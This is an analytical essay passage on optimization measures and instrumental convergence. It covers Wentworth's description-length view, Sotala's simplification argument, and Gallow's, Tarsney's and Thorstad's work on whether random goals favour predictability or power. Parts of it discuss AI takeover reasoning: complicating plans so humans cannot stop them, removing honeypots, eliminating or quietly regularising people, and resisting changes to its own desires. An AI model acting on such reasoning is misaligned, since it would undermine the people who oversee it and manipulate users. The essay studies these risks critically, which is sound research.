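In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring optimization by how small a fraction of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the actual one. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction. The second-best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, and the best of a million scores about 20.

This measure depends on how highly an outcome ranks, not on how predictable it was. Suppose an agent can receive 0, 10 or 20 units of something and prefers more. Always receiving 10 scores 0.58 bits, since two of the three outcomes are at least that good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) extends the measure to actions by averaging over their possible outcomes. An even chance of 0 or 20 then scores 0.79 bits, more than the guaranteed 10, although its outcome is less predictable.

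*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) makes narrowing part of the definition of an *optimizing system*. Such a system tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A team of builders with a pile of lumber and a blueprint is an example. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders replace them the next day. A bottle cap keeps water molecules in a small space, but it isn't an optimizing system because a molecule that got outside would have no tendency to return.

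By this definition, every optimizing system narrows the range of outcomes, but it doesn't have to reduce disturbances to do so. The builders can finish the house without stopping the person who removes the walls. Like Ashby's regulator, they turn many disturbances into few outcomes. They could also put up a fence to reduce the disturbances, and both methods fit the definition equally well.

Narrowing the range of outcomes for one thing also tends to widen it for another. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world survives. No one knows its setting, but an agent can force it into the safe position. This removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least one bit of entropy to go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. The agent benefits because it cares about the switch and not about the photon. Yudkowsky argues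 that an agent without this division between things it cares about and everything else could never optimize.

### Turning a utility function into a code

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, states the idea more precisely for any agent that maximizes expected utility. The argument relies on efficient codes, which use short descriptions for common things and long ones for rare things. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for the letter E but four signals for Q. The code with the shortest average length describes an outcome with probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits, which is also the formula for surprise.

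An agent's utility function *u* can define such a code. Suppose there are finitely many possible outcomes *x*. For any positive constant α, let

$$M_2(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha u(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x e^{\alpha u(x)}.$$

Dividing by Z makes the values add up to 1, so M₂ is a probability distribution, and it gives better outcomes higher probabilities. Under the code for M₂, the description of outcome *x* has length

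$$-\log_2 M_2(x) = \log_2 Z - \frac{\alpha}{\ln 2}\,u(x).$$

The better the outcome, the shorter its description. Now let M₁ be the distribution of outcomes that the agent's chosen action would produce. Averaging over M₁ gives

$$E_{M_1}[-\log_2 M_2(x)] = \log_2 Z - \frac{\alpha}{\ln 2}\,E_{M_1}[u(x)].$$

The agent's action doesn't affect Z or α, so maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing average description length.

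Unlike a SMiRL agent's model, M₂ represents what the agent wants rather than what it has come to expect, so M₂ stays the same no matter how long a bad situation lasts.

Wentworth assumed a finite set of outcomes, and a reader asked about goals without an upper limit, such as making ever more paperclips. For such goals, the normalizing constant Z is infinite, and so is the length of every description. Wentworth replied that outcomes can still be compared if the differences between their description lengths are finite. For example, one outcome's description may be 3 bits shorter than another's.

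### The entropy term

The case that every optimizer wants a more predictable world comes from splitting the average description length into two parts:

$$E_{M_1}[-\log_2 M_2(x)] = H(M_1) + D(M_1 \,\|\, M_2).$$

H(M₁) is the entropy of the outcome. D is the *divergence* of M₁ from M₂, which is the average of log₂(M₁/M₂) under M₁. It is zero when M₁ and M₂ are the same and positive otherwise. Wentworth interprets the two terms as two goals: making the world more predictable and making it resemble M₂. Since any utility function has an M₂, this interpretation may seem to imply that every maximizer has predictability as a goal in itself.

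A simple tie shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose an agent's utility is the amount it receives, which can be 0, 10 or 20, and α is set so that each extra 10 units shortens the description by 1 bit. M₂ then gives the three amounts probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

| Plan | Expected amount | Entropy | Divergence from M₂ | Average description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 0 bits | 1.81 bits | 1.81 bits |
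| 0 or 20, with equal probability | 10 | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 1.81 bits |

The gamble has one bit more entropy and one bit less divergence, so the agent is indifferent. If the chance of receiving 20 rose to 60%, the expected amount would be 12, and the agent would choose the gamble over a guaranteed 10.

The running example shows the same thing for goals of different shapes. Suppose θ can take many closely spaced values over a wide but finite range, and each unit of utility shortens the description by 1 bit. Cutting the standard deviation of θ from 4 to 2 has these effects:

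| Utility | Change in entropy | Change in divergence | Change in average description |
|---|---|---|---|
| −(θ − 10)²/4 | −1 bit | −2 bits | −3 bits |
| θ | −1 bit | +1 bit | 0 |
| (θ − 10)²/4 | −1 bit | +4 bits | +3 bits |

The rows are the concave, straight and convex cases from before, with gains of 3, 0 and −3. Entropy falls by one bit in every row, even where the agent loses, so the entropy term can't explain why one agent wants a calmer environment and another doesn't. The difference comes entirely from the divergence, which depends on the shape of the utility function.

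The entropy term also doesn't measure how much of an agent's gain comes from predictability. Multiplying or dividing all utilities by 10 leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but it changes the concave agent's gain from 3 bits to 30 or 0.3. Entropy falls by 1 bit in every case. That is a small part of the 30-bit gain but more than the entire 0.3-bit gain, where divergence rises by 0.7 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows more generally that switching from utility to description length only adds a constant to utility (once the sign is reversed and the units match), so the extra "bits" an action achieves are just extra utility.

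### Holding the entropy fixed

Wentworth also showed how to remove the entropy term without changing what the agent does. Suppose an agent can determine an outcome by tossing a coin or rolling a die. The coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the die about 2.6 bits, so the choice appears to affect how predictable the world is. Now suppose the coin is tossed and the die is rolled regardless, the description of the world includes both results, and the agent chooses only which result to use. The total entropy is about 3.6 bits either way, so only the divergence can differ.

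The same change works for the choice between the sure 10 and the gamble. Suppose a coin toss decides the gamble, and the coin is tossed whether or not the agent accepts. If the agent takes the sure 10, the amount is certain but the result of the toss is still uncertain. If it gambles, the toss also determines the amount. The goal doesn't depend on the coin itself, so the new M₂ gives heads and tails equal probability, which adds 1 bit to every description.

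| Plan, with the coin included | Entropy | Divergence | Average description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 1 bit | 1.81 bits | 2.81 bits |
| 0 or 20, depending on the coin | 1 bit | 1.81 bits | 2.81 bits |

The two plans now tie on every measure. Their entropy differed earlier because the description left out the coin. If an incentive depends on how the situation is described, while the agent's behaviour stays the same, it is not evidence that the agent wants predictability.

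A better argument for universality is that an agent able to produce any distribution of outcomes would always bring about its best outcome, so the entropy would be zero. A reader of Wentworth's post concluded that the decomposition was "all about the entropy term". Wentworth replied that the divergence still determines which outcome the agent chooses. Always receiving 0 is as predictable as always receiving 20, but its description is 2 bits longer, so the agent would rather gamble between the two than be certain of 0.

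Still, the reader described a real tendency. An agent with complete control and a single best outcome would leave no uncertainty about the outcome. The tendency is weaker for an agent with many equally good outcomes. Another reader imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and an agent that likes three-quarters of them equally. Specifying one of its preferred states still takes 99.58 of the original 100 bits, so the agent can succeed while narrowing the range of outcomes by less than half a bit. Wentworth saw this as an advantage of the theory, because an agent with so many preferred outcomes is easy to satisfy and leaves other agents plenty of room.

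An agent that always wants more may have no best outcome. Flint notes that someone trying to increase a bank balance has a direction but no fixed target. Such an agent would keep choosing options with higher expected balances, which may not be the most predictable ones.

### Reaching the peak or matching the whole

An agent could instead try to produce all of M₂, including its less likely outcomes. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, distinguish two ways of using a *desire distribution*, which describes the observations that an agent wants. An *evidence objective* favours actions whose results have high probability under that distribution, on average. A *divergence objective* favours actions whose results have the same distribution. In the notation above, the agent chooses its action to

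$$\text{maximize } E_{M_1}[\log_2 M_2(x)] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{minimize } D(M_1 \,\|\, M_2).$$

The evidence objective is Wentworth's description length with the sign reversed, so it covers every expected-utility maximizer on a finite set of outcomes. The divergence objective subtracts the entropy from the description length, so it favours the less predictable of two plans whose descriptions are equally long on average.

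Millidge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a desire distribution that mixes two normal distributions, one with mean 1 and variance 1 and the other with mean 4 and variance 0.4. A computer adjusted the predicted distribution, which could also mix two normal distributions with any means and variances. Under the evidence objective, the predicted distribution collapsed into an extremely sharp spike at the highest point of the desire distribution. It matched the desire distribution almost perfectly under the divergence objective, including both peaks and the spread around them.

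The running example shows when this difference matters. Suppose the desire distribution for θ is normal, with mean 10 and standard deviation *s*. The evidence objective then amounts to a squared loss around 10, like that of a set-point controller. These are the gains from cutting the actual standard deviation from 4 to 2:

| Desired standard deviation, s | Gain under the evidence objective | Gain under the divergence objective |
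|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 bits | −0.46 bits |
| 2 | 2.16 bits | 1.16 bits |
| 1 | 8.66 bits | 7.66 bits |
| 0.5 | 34.6 bits | 33.6 bits |

The gains always differ by the one bit of entropy that the cut removes. When *s* is 4, the environment already has the desired spread, so the agent with the divergence objective loses from the cut. When *s* is 0.5, the one-bit difference is less than 3% of the gain. The agent with the divergence objective gains from the cut whenever *s* is below about 2.9.

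The two objectives become more similar as the desire distribution becomes more sharply peaked. If nearly all its probability is on one outcome, an agent can match the distribution only by producing that outcome nearly every time, which is also how it reaches the peak. Millidge and colleagues note that the objectives become identical in the limit.

Ashby's target of keeping the outcome constant at *a* corresponds to a desire distribution of this kind. For such a controller, reaching the peak, matching the distribution and making the outcome predictable at *a* all require the same thing. A theory developed from thermostats therefore works without distinguishing them, which makes it easy to treat predictability as part of control. The distinction matters when an agent accepts or wants a range of outcomes.

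For example, someone who expects sun on 60% of days and rain on 40% is less surprised on average by constant sun than by the mixture they expect. If those percentages instead describe what an agent wants, constant sun also scores better than the desired mixture under the evidence objective. Under the divergence objective, the desired mixture scores better because its divergence is zero, compared with 0.74 bits for constant sun, so the agent has a reason to keep the rain.

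This can require giving up other rewards. Millidge and colleagues discuss experiments in which people choose repeatedly between an option that wins 90% of the time and one that wins 10% of the time. Always choosing the better option would win 90% of the time, but many people choose the worse one on about 10% of trials. This habit, called *probability matching*, lowers their success rate to 82%. Millidge and colleagues suggest that people may be minimizing divergence, and that the extra exploration could help them when conditions change. But people might choose the worse option because they are looking for patterns in the wins and losses, and Millidge and colleagues call for more experiments to determine which objective people follow.

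### Information and the choice of variables

The paper mainly aims to explain curiosity. The entropy of an agent's observations comes partly from noise that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state of the world, and partly from information the observations provide about that state. Because the divergence objective rewards entropy, it can reward learning, but it can also reward noise, as did the goal of the agent that watched a tile of random signals forever.

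An evidence objective is an expected utility, and free information never lowers an expected utility. Oi's firm, for example, earned a higher average profit when it saw the price first. Millidge and colleagues also argue that an evidence objective in effect requires an agent to gain as little information as possible, which is too strong. The entropy term appears to impose a penalty, but the divergence term can offset it, as in the tie between the sure 10 and the gamble.

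A divergence objective gives an agent a preference for variety that depends on which variables the objective covers. If it covers only the amount received, an agent with the M₂ from the tie prefers the gamble, because the gamble's divergence is 0.81 bits and the other plan's is 1.81. If it also covers the coin, both plans have a divergence of 1.81 bits and the preference disappears. More generally, once the objective includes enough background noise that no action can change the total entropy, minimizing divergence is the same as maximizing expected utility. A designer who wanted an AI to maintain varied weather would therefore have to define the objective over the weather, not over every particle in the atmosphere.

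### Predictable outcomes in varied worlds

The entropies in these arguments measure uncertainty about what will happen under an agent's policy, not how much the parts of the world differ from one another. A planned garden with thousands of species can therefore have low entropy.

Short descriptions don't imply a simple world either. A reader asked Wentworth about someone who wants a wall with as many cubbyholes for pigeons as possible. Each added hole increases the number of ways to arrange them, so the wall becomes more complex as it gets closer to the goal. Wentworth answered that the code should give smooth walls even longer descriptions. A wall full of holes then has the shorter description, but only in the code that the goal defines.

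Another reader gave the example of a slow program that holds up a computer server. Making the program faster frees the server for many different tasks, so the server's overall activity may become more varied. Wentworth replied that the optimization applies to the target, such as the program's running time, not to the whole system.

Flint's example of a tree shows that narrowing the range of outcomes can reduce uniformity. A sealed space 100 metres on each side contains soil, air and a seed. The vast majority of the ways to arrange its atoms are a uniform haze of gas. Only a tiny fraction contain a living tree, and fewer still contain a fully grown one. As the seed grows, the contents of the space move into an extremely small set of arrangements, but they also develop roots, branches and leaves. A heap of identical paperclips is an extremely rare arrangement of atoms too, so we can't tell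 from the smallness of a target whether reaching it would make the world more uniform.

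## Whether most goals favour a simpler world

An optimizer can narrow the range of outcomes without wanting a calmer or more uniform world. *Simplifying the environment*, the 2016 post in which Kaj Sotala proposed simplification as a convergent instrumental goal, gives a different reason to expect the incentive in almost every agent. A simpler world is easier to predict, so an agent could pursue the same goal with less computation. Go, for example, is harder than chess because it has more possible moves and because a single stone can change the game in ways that are hard to foresee.

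Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. The more interacting parts an environment has, the harder it is to predict.
2. Prediction uses resources that the agent could spend on its goal.
3. Simplifying the environment takes fewer resources than coping with it.
4. The goal does not depend on anything that the simplification removes.

If all four premises hold, simplifying the world is useful for any goal. Sotala describes the drive as making the world more predictable "in a way that aligns with your goals", which builds the fourth premise into the definition. A simplification that suits a goal can't harm it, so the open question is how many goals allow such a simplification.

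### Interacting parts

Interactions between parts make prediction hard much more than the number of parts does. Suppose a cook is making two dishes, each with ten stages, so the kitchen can be in 100 states. If the dishes affect each other, the cook may need a separate rule for each state. If they don't, 20 rules are enough, ten for each dish. With five dishes, the cook may need 100,000 rules if the dishes affect each other, but only 50 if they don't. Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), prove that solutions to separate tasks combine into a solution to the whole when each action changes the state of only one task.

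They also wrote a program called Toast, which simulates a short-order cook. An egg in its kitchen can only go from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked, so its present state determines the next step. Any clean fork will do, and washing a dirty one makes it usable again. In one run the program made an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, and set the table. It worked on the toast while butter melted. It stored no plan, because it could check the state of each ingredient and look up what to do next.

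This kitchen is easy to work in, although it can still be in a great many states. An agent that wants easier predictions could therefore separate the parts of its world and leave each part as varied as before. In one of Sotala's own examples, programmers do this by writing layers of software that hide the details of the layers below, which makes the system easier to work with but adds parts to it.

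### The price of prediction

Oi's firm is a hard test for the second premise, because it earns more when prices vary. Seeing the price before it chooses its output is worth 8 to the firm when the standard deviation is 4, and 2 when the standard deviation is 2. Now suppose the firm has to buy a forecast to see the price:

| Cost of a forecast | Best profit when σ = 4 | Best profit when σ = 2 | Gain from calmer prices |
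|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 51 | −6 |
| 3 | 55 | 50 | −5 |
| 6 | 52 | 50 | −2 |
| 9 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The firm can always refuse the forecast and earn 50, so an expensive forecast removes its reason to prefer varied prices but doesn't make it prefer steady ones.

The firm can instead gain from steadier prices if they are also much easier to forecast. If a forecast costs 7.5 when σ is 4 and 0.5 when σ is 2, the firm earns 50.5 with the varied prices and 51.5 with the steadier ones. Its gain from steadier prices can't exceed 2, because it never earns more than 52 with them or less than 50 with the varied ones.

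The premise is more plausible for an agent with utility θ. Such an agent is indifferent to variation in θ, so any saving in computation would make it prefer a world where θ varies less. The preference may be very weak, though. Sotala treats simplification as part of the more general drives to acquire resources and improve one's own thinking, and an agent that could buy more computers cheaply would have little need to simplify its world.

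### Keeping things in their places

The third premise has a history in research on planning. Hammond and Converse argued in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* (1991) that an agent that works in the same surroundings for a long time can create and maintain regularities as well as discover them. Hammond, Converse and Grass developed the idea in *The stabilization of environments* (1995), with everyday examples. People put their glasses back in the same cupboard, eat dinner at the same hour and restock the pantry before it is empty. They leave a paper on the desk in the evening so they will see it in the morning.

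Such habits save time when people benefit from them often enough. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to find a glass that could be anywhere, 2 seconds to find one that is always in the same cupboard, and an extra 5 seconds to put it back there. Each use then saves 13 seconds. But someone who puts a hammer away every day and needs it once a week spends 35 seconds a week to save 18. *Learning and Enforcement* (Hammond, 1990) also describes trade-offs an agent has to make when it imposes order on its surroundings.

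Hospitals impose order on a larger scale. Staff can't see germs, and constantly testing every patient and surface would be impractical. Agre and Horswill explain that hospitals instead set rules for which rooms and instruments are kept clean and how people must wash before touching them. A nurse can then treat anything in a sealed wrapper as sterile without checking it. The rules apply even when nobody needs them, so staff would keep disinfecting the bathrooms in a week without patients.

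Some of these habits leave the environment unchanged. One of the three researchers always arrived at conferences as late as possible and left as late as possible on the last day. This plan worked for any schedule, so the researcher didn't need to know the schedule, and the conferences remained as varied as before.

According to Agre and Horswill, such practices stabilize the relationship between an agent and the materials it regularly uses. The third premise is therefore well supported for kitchens, desks and hospital wards, but much less so for whole societies or ecosystems, where most of the variety never gets in the agent's way and the agent would face far more resistance.

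Living things can often improve their memory instead of changing their environment, but memory takes up brain tissue. *Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction* (2022) models this choice. Its active agents stabilise their surroundings, which makes a longer memory worthwhile, and a feature becomes more efficient to remember the longer it lasts. Agents that are poor at stabilising their surroundings then become less competitive. So simplifying the environment beats coping with its variety in some settings, but how much an agent gains depends on how good it is at simplifying.

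### Rivals and other losses

The fourth premise fails for the nature-reserve manager, whose goal is a number of species, and for the buyer who profits from comparing different suppliers. Sotala adds the case of an agent with rivals. Losing Go players sometimes complicate the game on purpose, to confuse the opponent and in the hope of getting lucky. The chance of getting lucky is also why the satisficer with a threshold of 12 and a mean of 10 preferred a higher σ.

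An agent that is already ahead may also prefer complexity if it handles complexity better than its rival does. Suppose an AI finds the right move 99% of the time in simple positions and its opponent finds it 95% of the time. In complicated positions, the figures are 90% and 50%. Complexity makes the AI's mistakes ten times as common but increases the AI's lead from 4 percentage points to 40. A commenter on Sotala's post gave further examples of agents that complicate things for others, such as people who encrypt their messages and squid that squirt ink.

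These cases limit the argument's application to AI, because an AI that wanted to take power would be in a contest with people. Sotala thought that such an AI might complicate the parts of its plan that people could otherwise predict and stop. But he also thought the world was already so complicated that any takeover plan would be hard to carry out reliably, even for a superintelligence. He suggested that defenders could exploit this by setting up "active honeypots", measures that make the human response much harder to model. An AI might have to remove these before it tried to take over, and people would notice it doing so.

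Destruction can also make a world harder to understand, so an agent that doesn't know what will remain afterwards does better to leave a complex but familiar environment as it is.

### Whose behaviour the examples describe

Sotala's evidence for a general drive comes mostly from what people and their bodies do. The commenter who attributed insurance to risk aversion gave the same explanation for people's reluctance to change things that work tolerably well, and added that habits and conventions simply save effort. Sotala accepted these points.

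The remaining examples have similar explanations. Homeostasis is a set-point goal, and houses help people's bodies meet it by keeping indoor temperatures steady. Such a goal makes V concave, so the opposing view would also predict a preference for calm. That preference doesn't show how an agent with a linear or convex goal would behave.

A Go program would be a better test. Sotala suggested that DeepMind's AlphaGo gave up points in exchange for simpler positions, though he said he had no source he could formally cite. Even if it did, the reason could be its goal rather than a need to save computation. A program rewarded for winning, whatever the margin, is a result satisficer, and one that is ahead gains from less variation. One could separate the two explanations by giving such a program unlimited time to calculate. If it gave up points only to save computation, it should then stop, but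 if it did so to protect its lead, it should continue wherever uncertainty about the opponent remained.

### Desires chosen at random

Examples can't settle what *most* goals favour, because no one has a representative sample of goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) instead imagines a superintelligence, Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. This follows Bostrom's suggestion that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that we should then treat Sia's desires as a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what a rational Sia would probably do.

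A "world" is a complete way things could turn out, and D(W) is how well world W satisfies Sia's desires. Gallow makes three assumptions about our uncertainty over those desires. The expected value of D(W) is the same for every world. D(W) is as likely to be above its expected value by any given amount as to be below it by the same amount. And learning how much Sia likes some worlds gives us no information about how much it likes the others.

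Gallow proves from these assumptions (Proposition 3) that, for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If Sia can only simplify its environment or leave it alone, it therefore has a 50% chance of choosing each. For every set of desires that favours the simpler world, a mirror-image set favours the varied one, much as the concave and convex cases in the running example gain and lose equal amounts.

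With three or more acts, the symmetry breaks. Let P_A(W) be the probability of world W if Sia chooses act A. Gallow uses the *magnitude* of this distribution,

$$\|P_A\| = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

which is 1 if the act leads to a single world for certain, and 1/√n if it leads to any of n worlds with equal probability. A lower magnitude means that the act leaves more to chance.

Magnitude matters because an act's expected utility averages Sia's desires over the worlds that might follow. An act that leads to only one world may have a very high or very low expected utility, but if it could lead to any of four, the good and bad ones partly cancel, so its expected utility is usually closer to the middle. When Sia's desires for the different worlds follow the same normal distribution, with standard deviation *s*, the act's expected utility has a standard deviation of *s*‖P_A‖. The best of three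 acts is usually well above average, and an act is more likely to be that good when its expected utility has a wider distribution.

| Act | Worlds that may follow | Magnitude | Probability that it is the best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 38% |
| B | 2, equally likely | 0.71 | 33% |
| C | 4, equally likely | 0.5 | 29% |

The same percentages appear in Gallow's own illustration. They are an instance of Proposition 4, under which an act that leaves less to chance is more likely to be the best one if desires are normally distributed. The act that leaves least to chance is also the most likely to be the worst, again with a probability of 38%. Between any two acts, each still has an even chance of being the better one.

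Under Proposition 5, each of *n* acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. With three acts, none can have a probability above 50%, because the other two have at least 25% each.

This partly supports the first answer, since random desires favour acts with predictable results. But favouring predictable results isn't quite the same as favouring simplicity. Gallow points out that an AI can't foresee what it will choose after improving its own intelligence, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. Simplifying the world could also leave more to chance if the consequences were hard to foresee.

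### Would Sia eliminate other agents?

Other agents are a large source of unpredictability, so a reader asked Gallow whether the bias would lead Sia to eliminate them. Gallow gave four replies.

One caution was that a bias in this sense can be very small, since it means only that an act has a probability above 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of acts. People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but any given person is very unlikely to choose it. The caution is fair, but the same formula also allows large biases. Suppose one of 100 acts leads to a single certain world, and each of the others leads to any of 100 equally likely worlds. The certain act is then best about 40% of the time, compared with 1% if all the acts were alike.

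Gallow also stressed that magnitude measures how predictable the whole of history is, given the act, and not just how predictable its final period is. This supports a third reply, that eliminating people could itself make history less predictable, because people may well be less predictable when they are under attack. Suppose history has four equally likely courses if Sia leaves people alone. If Sia attacks them, the struggle could go eight equally likely ways, even if the world afterwards is perfectly predictable. Attacking then has a magnitude of 0.35 and leaving people alone has one of 0.5, so attacking leaves more to chance.

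The last reply was that a competing bias may favour keeping people around. Gallow shows that random desires also favour acts that allow more choices later. If Sia is offered five known prizes on successive days and can take only one, it has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day, since four of the five prizes come later. Other agents tend to force decisions on Sia, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. Gallow doesn't know which of the two biases would be larger in real decisions.

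The bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards safety, either. Suppose Sia can play up to five rounds of Russian roulette and can stop before any of them. Five of the six possible plans involve at least one round, so if Sia were equally likely to adopt any plan, it would have a five in six chance of pulling the trigger at least once.

Gallow did find one bias on Bostrom's list, towards preserving one's own desires. In a simple case, Sia can either choose between two outcomes using its current desires or adopt new desires before choosing, and the probability that it keeps its current desires is two-thirds. People who might change Sia's desires are therefore a special kind of disturbance, and Sia has some reason to stop them from doing so.

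Together, the replies are convincing about violent elimination but weaker against quieter ways of making people predictable. An AI that gradually led its users into regular habits might provoke no response, so neither the process nor the result would leave much to chance. People would also still be there to force decisions on the AI.

### How random are random desires?

The weakest part of Gallow's model is the independence of Sia's desires. It implies that Sia might love one world and hate another that differs only by a single coin toss. Suppose that 99 of Sia's 100 acts involve tossing ten coins and the other involves none, with everything else equally uncertain. Each of the 99 acts leaves 1,024 times as many possible worlds as the other act, so its expected utility is typically only 1/32 as large in magnitude. Sia would choose the act without coins about 47% of the time, compared with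 1% if it didn't care about coins. A bias this sensitive to trivial details may be weak evidence about agents whose desires have any structure.

More realistic desires could weaken or strengthen the bias. It weakens if the worlds that might follow from the same act tend to be similarly desirable. With a correlation of 0.5, the probabilities for the three acts in the table become 35%, 33% and 32%. The bias grows if different acts can lead to worlds that Sia regards as the same. Suppose act A leads to a beach, act B to a mountain, and act C to either one, depending on a coin toss. If Sia cares only about where it ends up, act C is never better than both of the others. If it can also care how it got there, and its desires are independent, act C is best about 30% of the time. Gallow prefers the second kind of model because real agents can care about what they do as well as what results. But a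 paperclip maximizer would care only about results, and most of the goals in this debate resemble a paperclip maximizer's.

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) avoids the independence assumption. It assumes only that swapping the utilities of two outcomes never changes how likely a set of utilities is, that no set of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. An agent's power is then the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

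This makes it possible to say when a simplification helps every goal. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and the agent gets the one it aims at 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Removing a source of noise raises its success rate to 90% and lowers the other two probabilities to 5%. The agent can still produce every lottery it could before by choosing its target at random, and it can now produce better ones whichever outcome it prefers. Tarsney proves that an agent almost certainly prefers a position that expands its range of lotteries in every direction like this, and would accept at least a small risk to reach it.

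Oi's firm isn't a counterexample, because the price swings it can see aren't noise, and steadier prices would remove some of the best results it can achieve.

When a simplification removes outcomes as well as noise, whether an agent benefits depends more on its goal. Suppose the agent could gain complete control over two of the three outcomes by making the third impossible. At least two-thirds of random agents would gain, because one of the remaining outcomes is their favourite. Most of the others would lose. For example, an agent that values only the third outcome would go from an 80% chance of success to none. If there were 100 outcomes and gaining complete control meant removing ten, at least 90% of random agents would gain. This supports the first answer much more strongly than anything in Gallow's model, but it depends on complete control over the remaining outcomes. Tarsney similarly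 concludes that predictions about unknown goals are most reliable for agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

For agents with less control, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what a random agent will choose. In a case from the proof that is especially relevant to variety, an agent faces four possible outcomes. It can either rule out any one it chooses, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of any one it chooses to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

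| Agent | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it favours one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Both acts have a magnitude of 0.58, so by Gallow's measure they leave the same amount to chance. But only ruling an outcome out reduces the number of things that can happen. The agent that is easy to please prefers fewer possibilities because it mainly needs to avoid the worst one, whereas the agent that is hard to please would rather keep all four and improve its odds of the best. Arguments from symmetry can't settle which kind of agent is more common, because that depends on how people build AI systems.

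Tarsney also leaves open whether seeking power means taking it from others. If several people order a pizza together and each would accept anyone else's suggestion, each of them can have any pizza they like. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way. An AI surrounded by cooperative people would have less reason to limit their choices than one that expected them to resist.

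*The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts part of Gallow's challenge. It argues that human override is a disadvantage for agents whatever their goals, but it uses the research on convergence only as supporting evidence and concedes that the size of the biases is an open question. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that scenarios of convergence tend to assume an agent with a single overriding goal, whereas humans and other evolved agents have no single utility function. This objection is relevant to Sotala's fourth premise. If a simplification has a 10% chance of harming any given goal, an agent with one goal will probably be unaffected, but an agent with 20 unrelated goals has an 88% chance that at least one will be harmed. It might still gain overall.

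### Helping a goal and pursuing the help

Even if a simpler world would help with most goals, few agents might try to bring one about. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims about power that apply equally well to simplicity:

| Thorstad's name | The claim, applied to a simpler world |
|---|---|
| Goal Realization | A simpler world would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals. |
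| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of agents would be likely to try to simplify the world. |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would be likely to do so to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. |

Sotala's first two premises support Goal Realization. Goal Pursuit needs the other two premises and further support, because an agent has to compare simplification with everything else it could do with the same effort. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, yet he is unlikely to try to become one. Similarly, stopping to simplify the roads would only make his milk-delivering AI late.

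The step to the third claim is even larger. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To show that AI systems would disempower humanity to get something useful, one has to show that they would care very little about the consequences. An agent may benefit from predictability both when it keeps its own tools in order and when it forces everyone into the same routine, but the second also requires it to find other people's losses acceptable.

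Thorstad argues that formal results don't close this gap. His main target is an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, which, like the one about the cherry, the apple and the banana, counts rearrangements of an agent's utilities. The earlier theorem implies that most rearrangements favour staying switched on, because being switched off is a single state that leads nowhere else. Thorstad imagines replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same count implies that most rearrangements favour going there.

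Defenders of the theorem can accept this, in which case a designer could make an AI harmless by offering it Dreamland. Or they can say that a sensible agent would see no real difference between counting sheep and being switched off, but then we can no longer predict what agents will do from the number of states. The objection also applies to counts of simple and varied worlds, since counting a forest as a million slightly different forests would not make an AI any more likely to want one.

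Thorstad also objects to the shuffling of utilities itself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but he was never as likely to have those values as his own. Training shapes an AI's values too, and Thorstad expects a capable system to learn enough about morality to avoid the worst ones. As an illustration, he told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it refused, citing the harm.

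The objection to counting is strong, but the chatbot's answer is weak evidence about behaviour. A model can describe the right action in a conversation and still do something else over a long task. In the balancing experiments, models drove quantities far past targets stated in the rules. Tarsney also notes that the argument for caution doesn't need a high probability. Even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad shows that the case for "likely" is incomplete, but the risk could still be too large to ignore.

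The world could also lose variety without anything as extreme as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The energy controller that made simulated office workers more regular had only a small incentive to do so, and it did not need to control anyone outside its building. If thousands of buildings used similar controllers, their individually modest effects could together make the habits of a whole city more alike.
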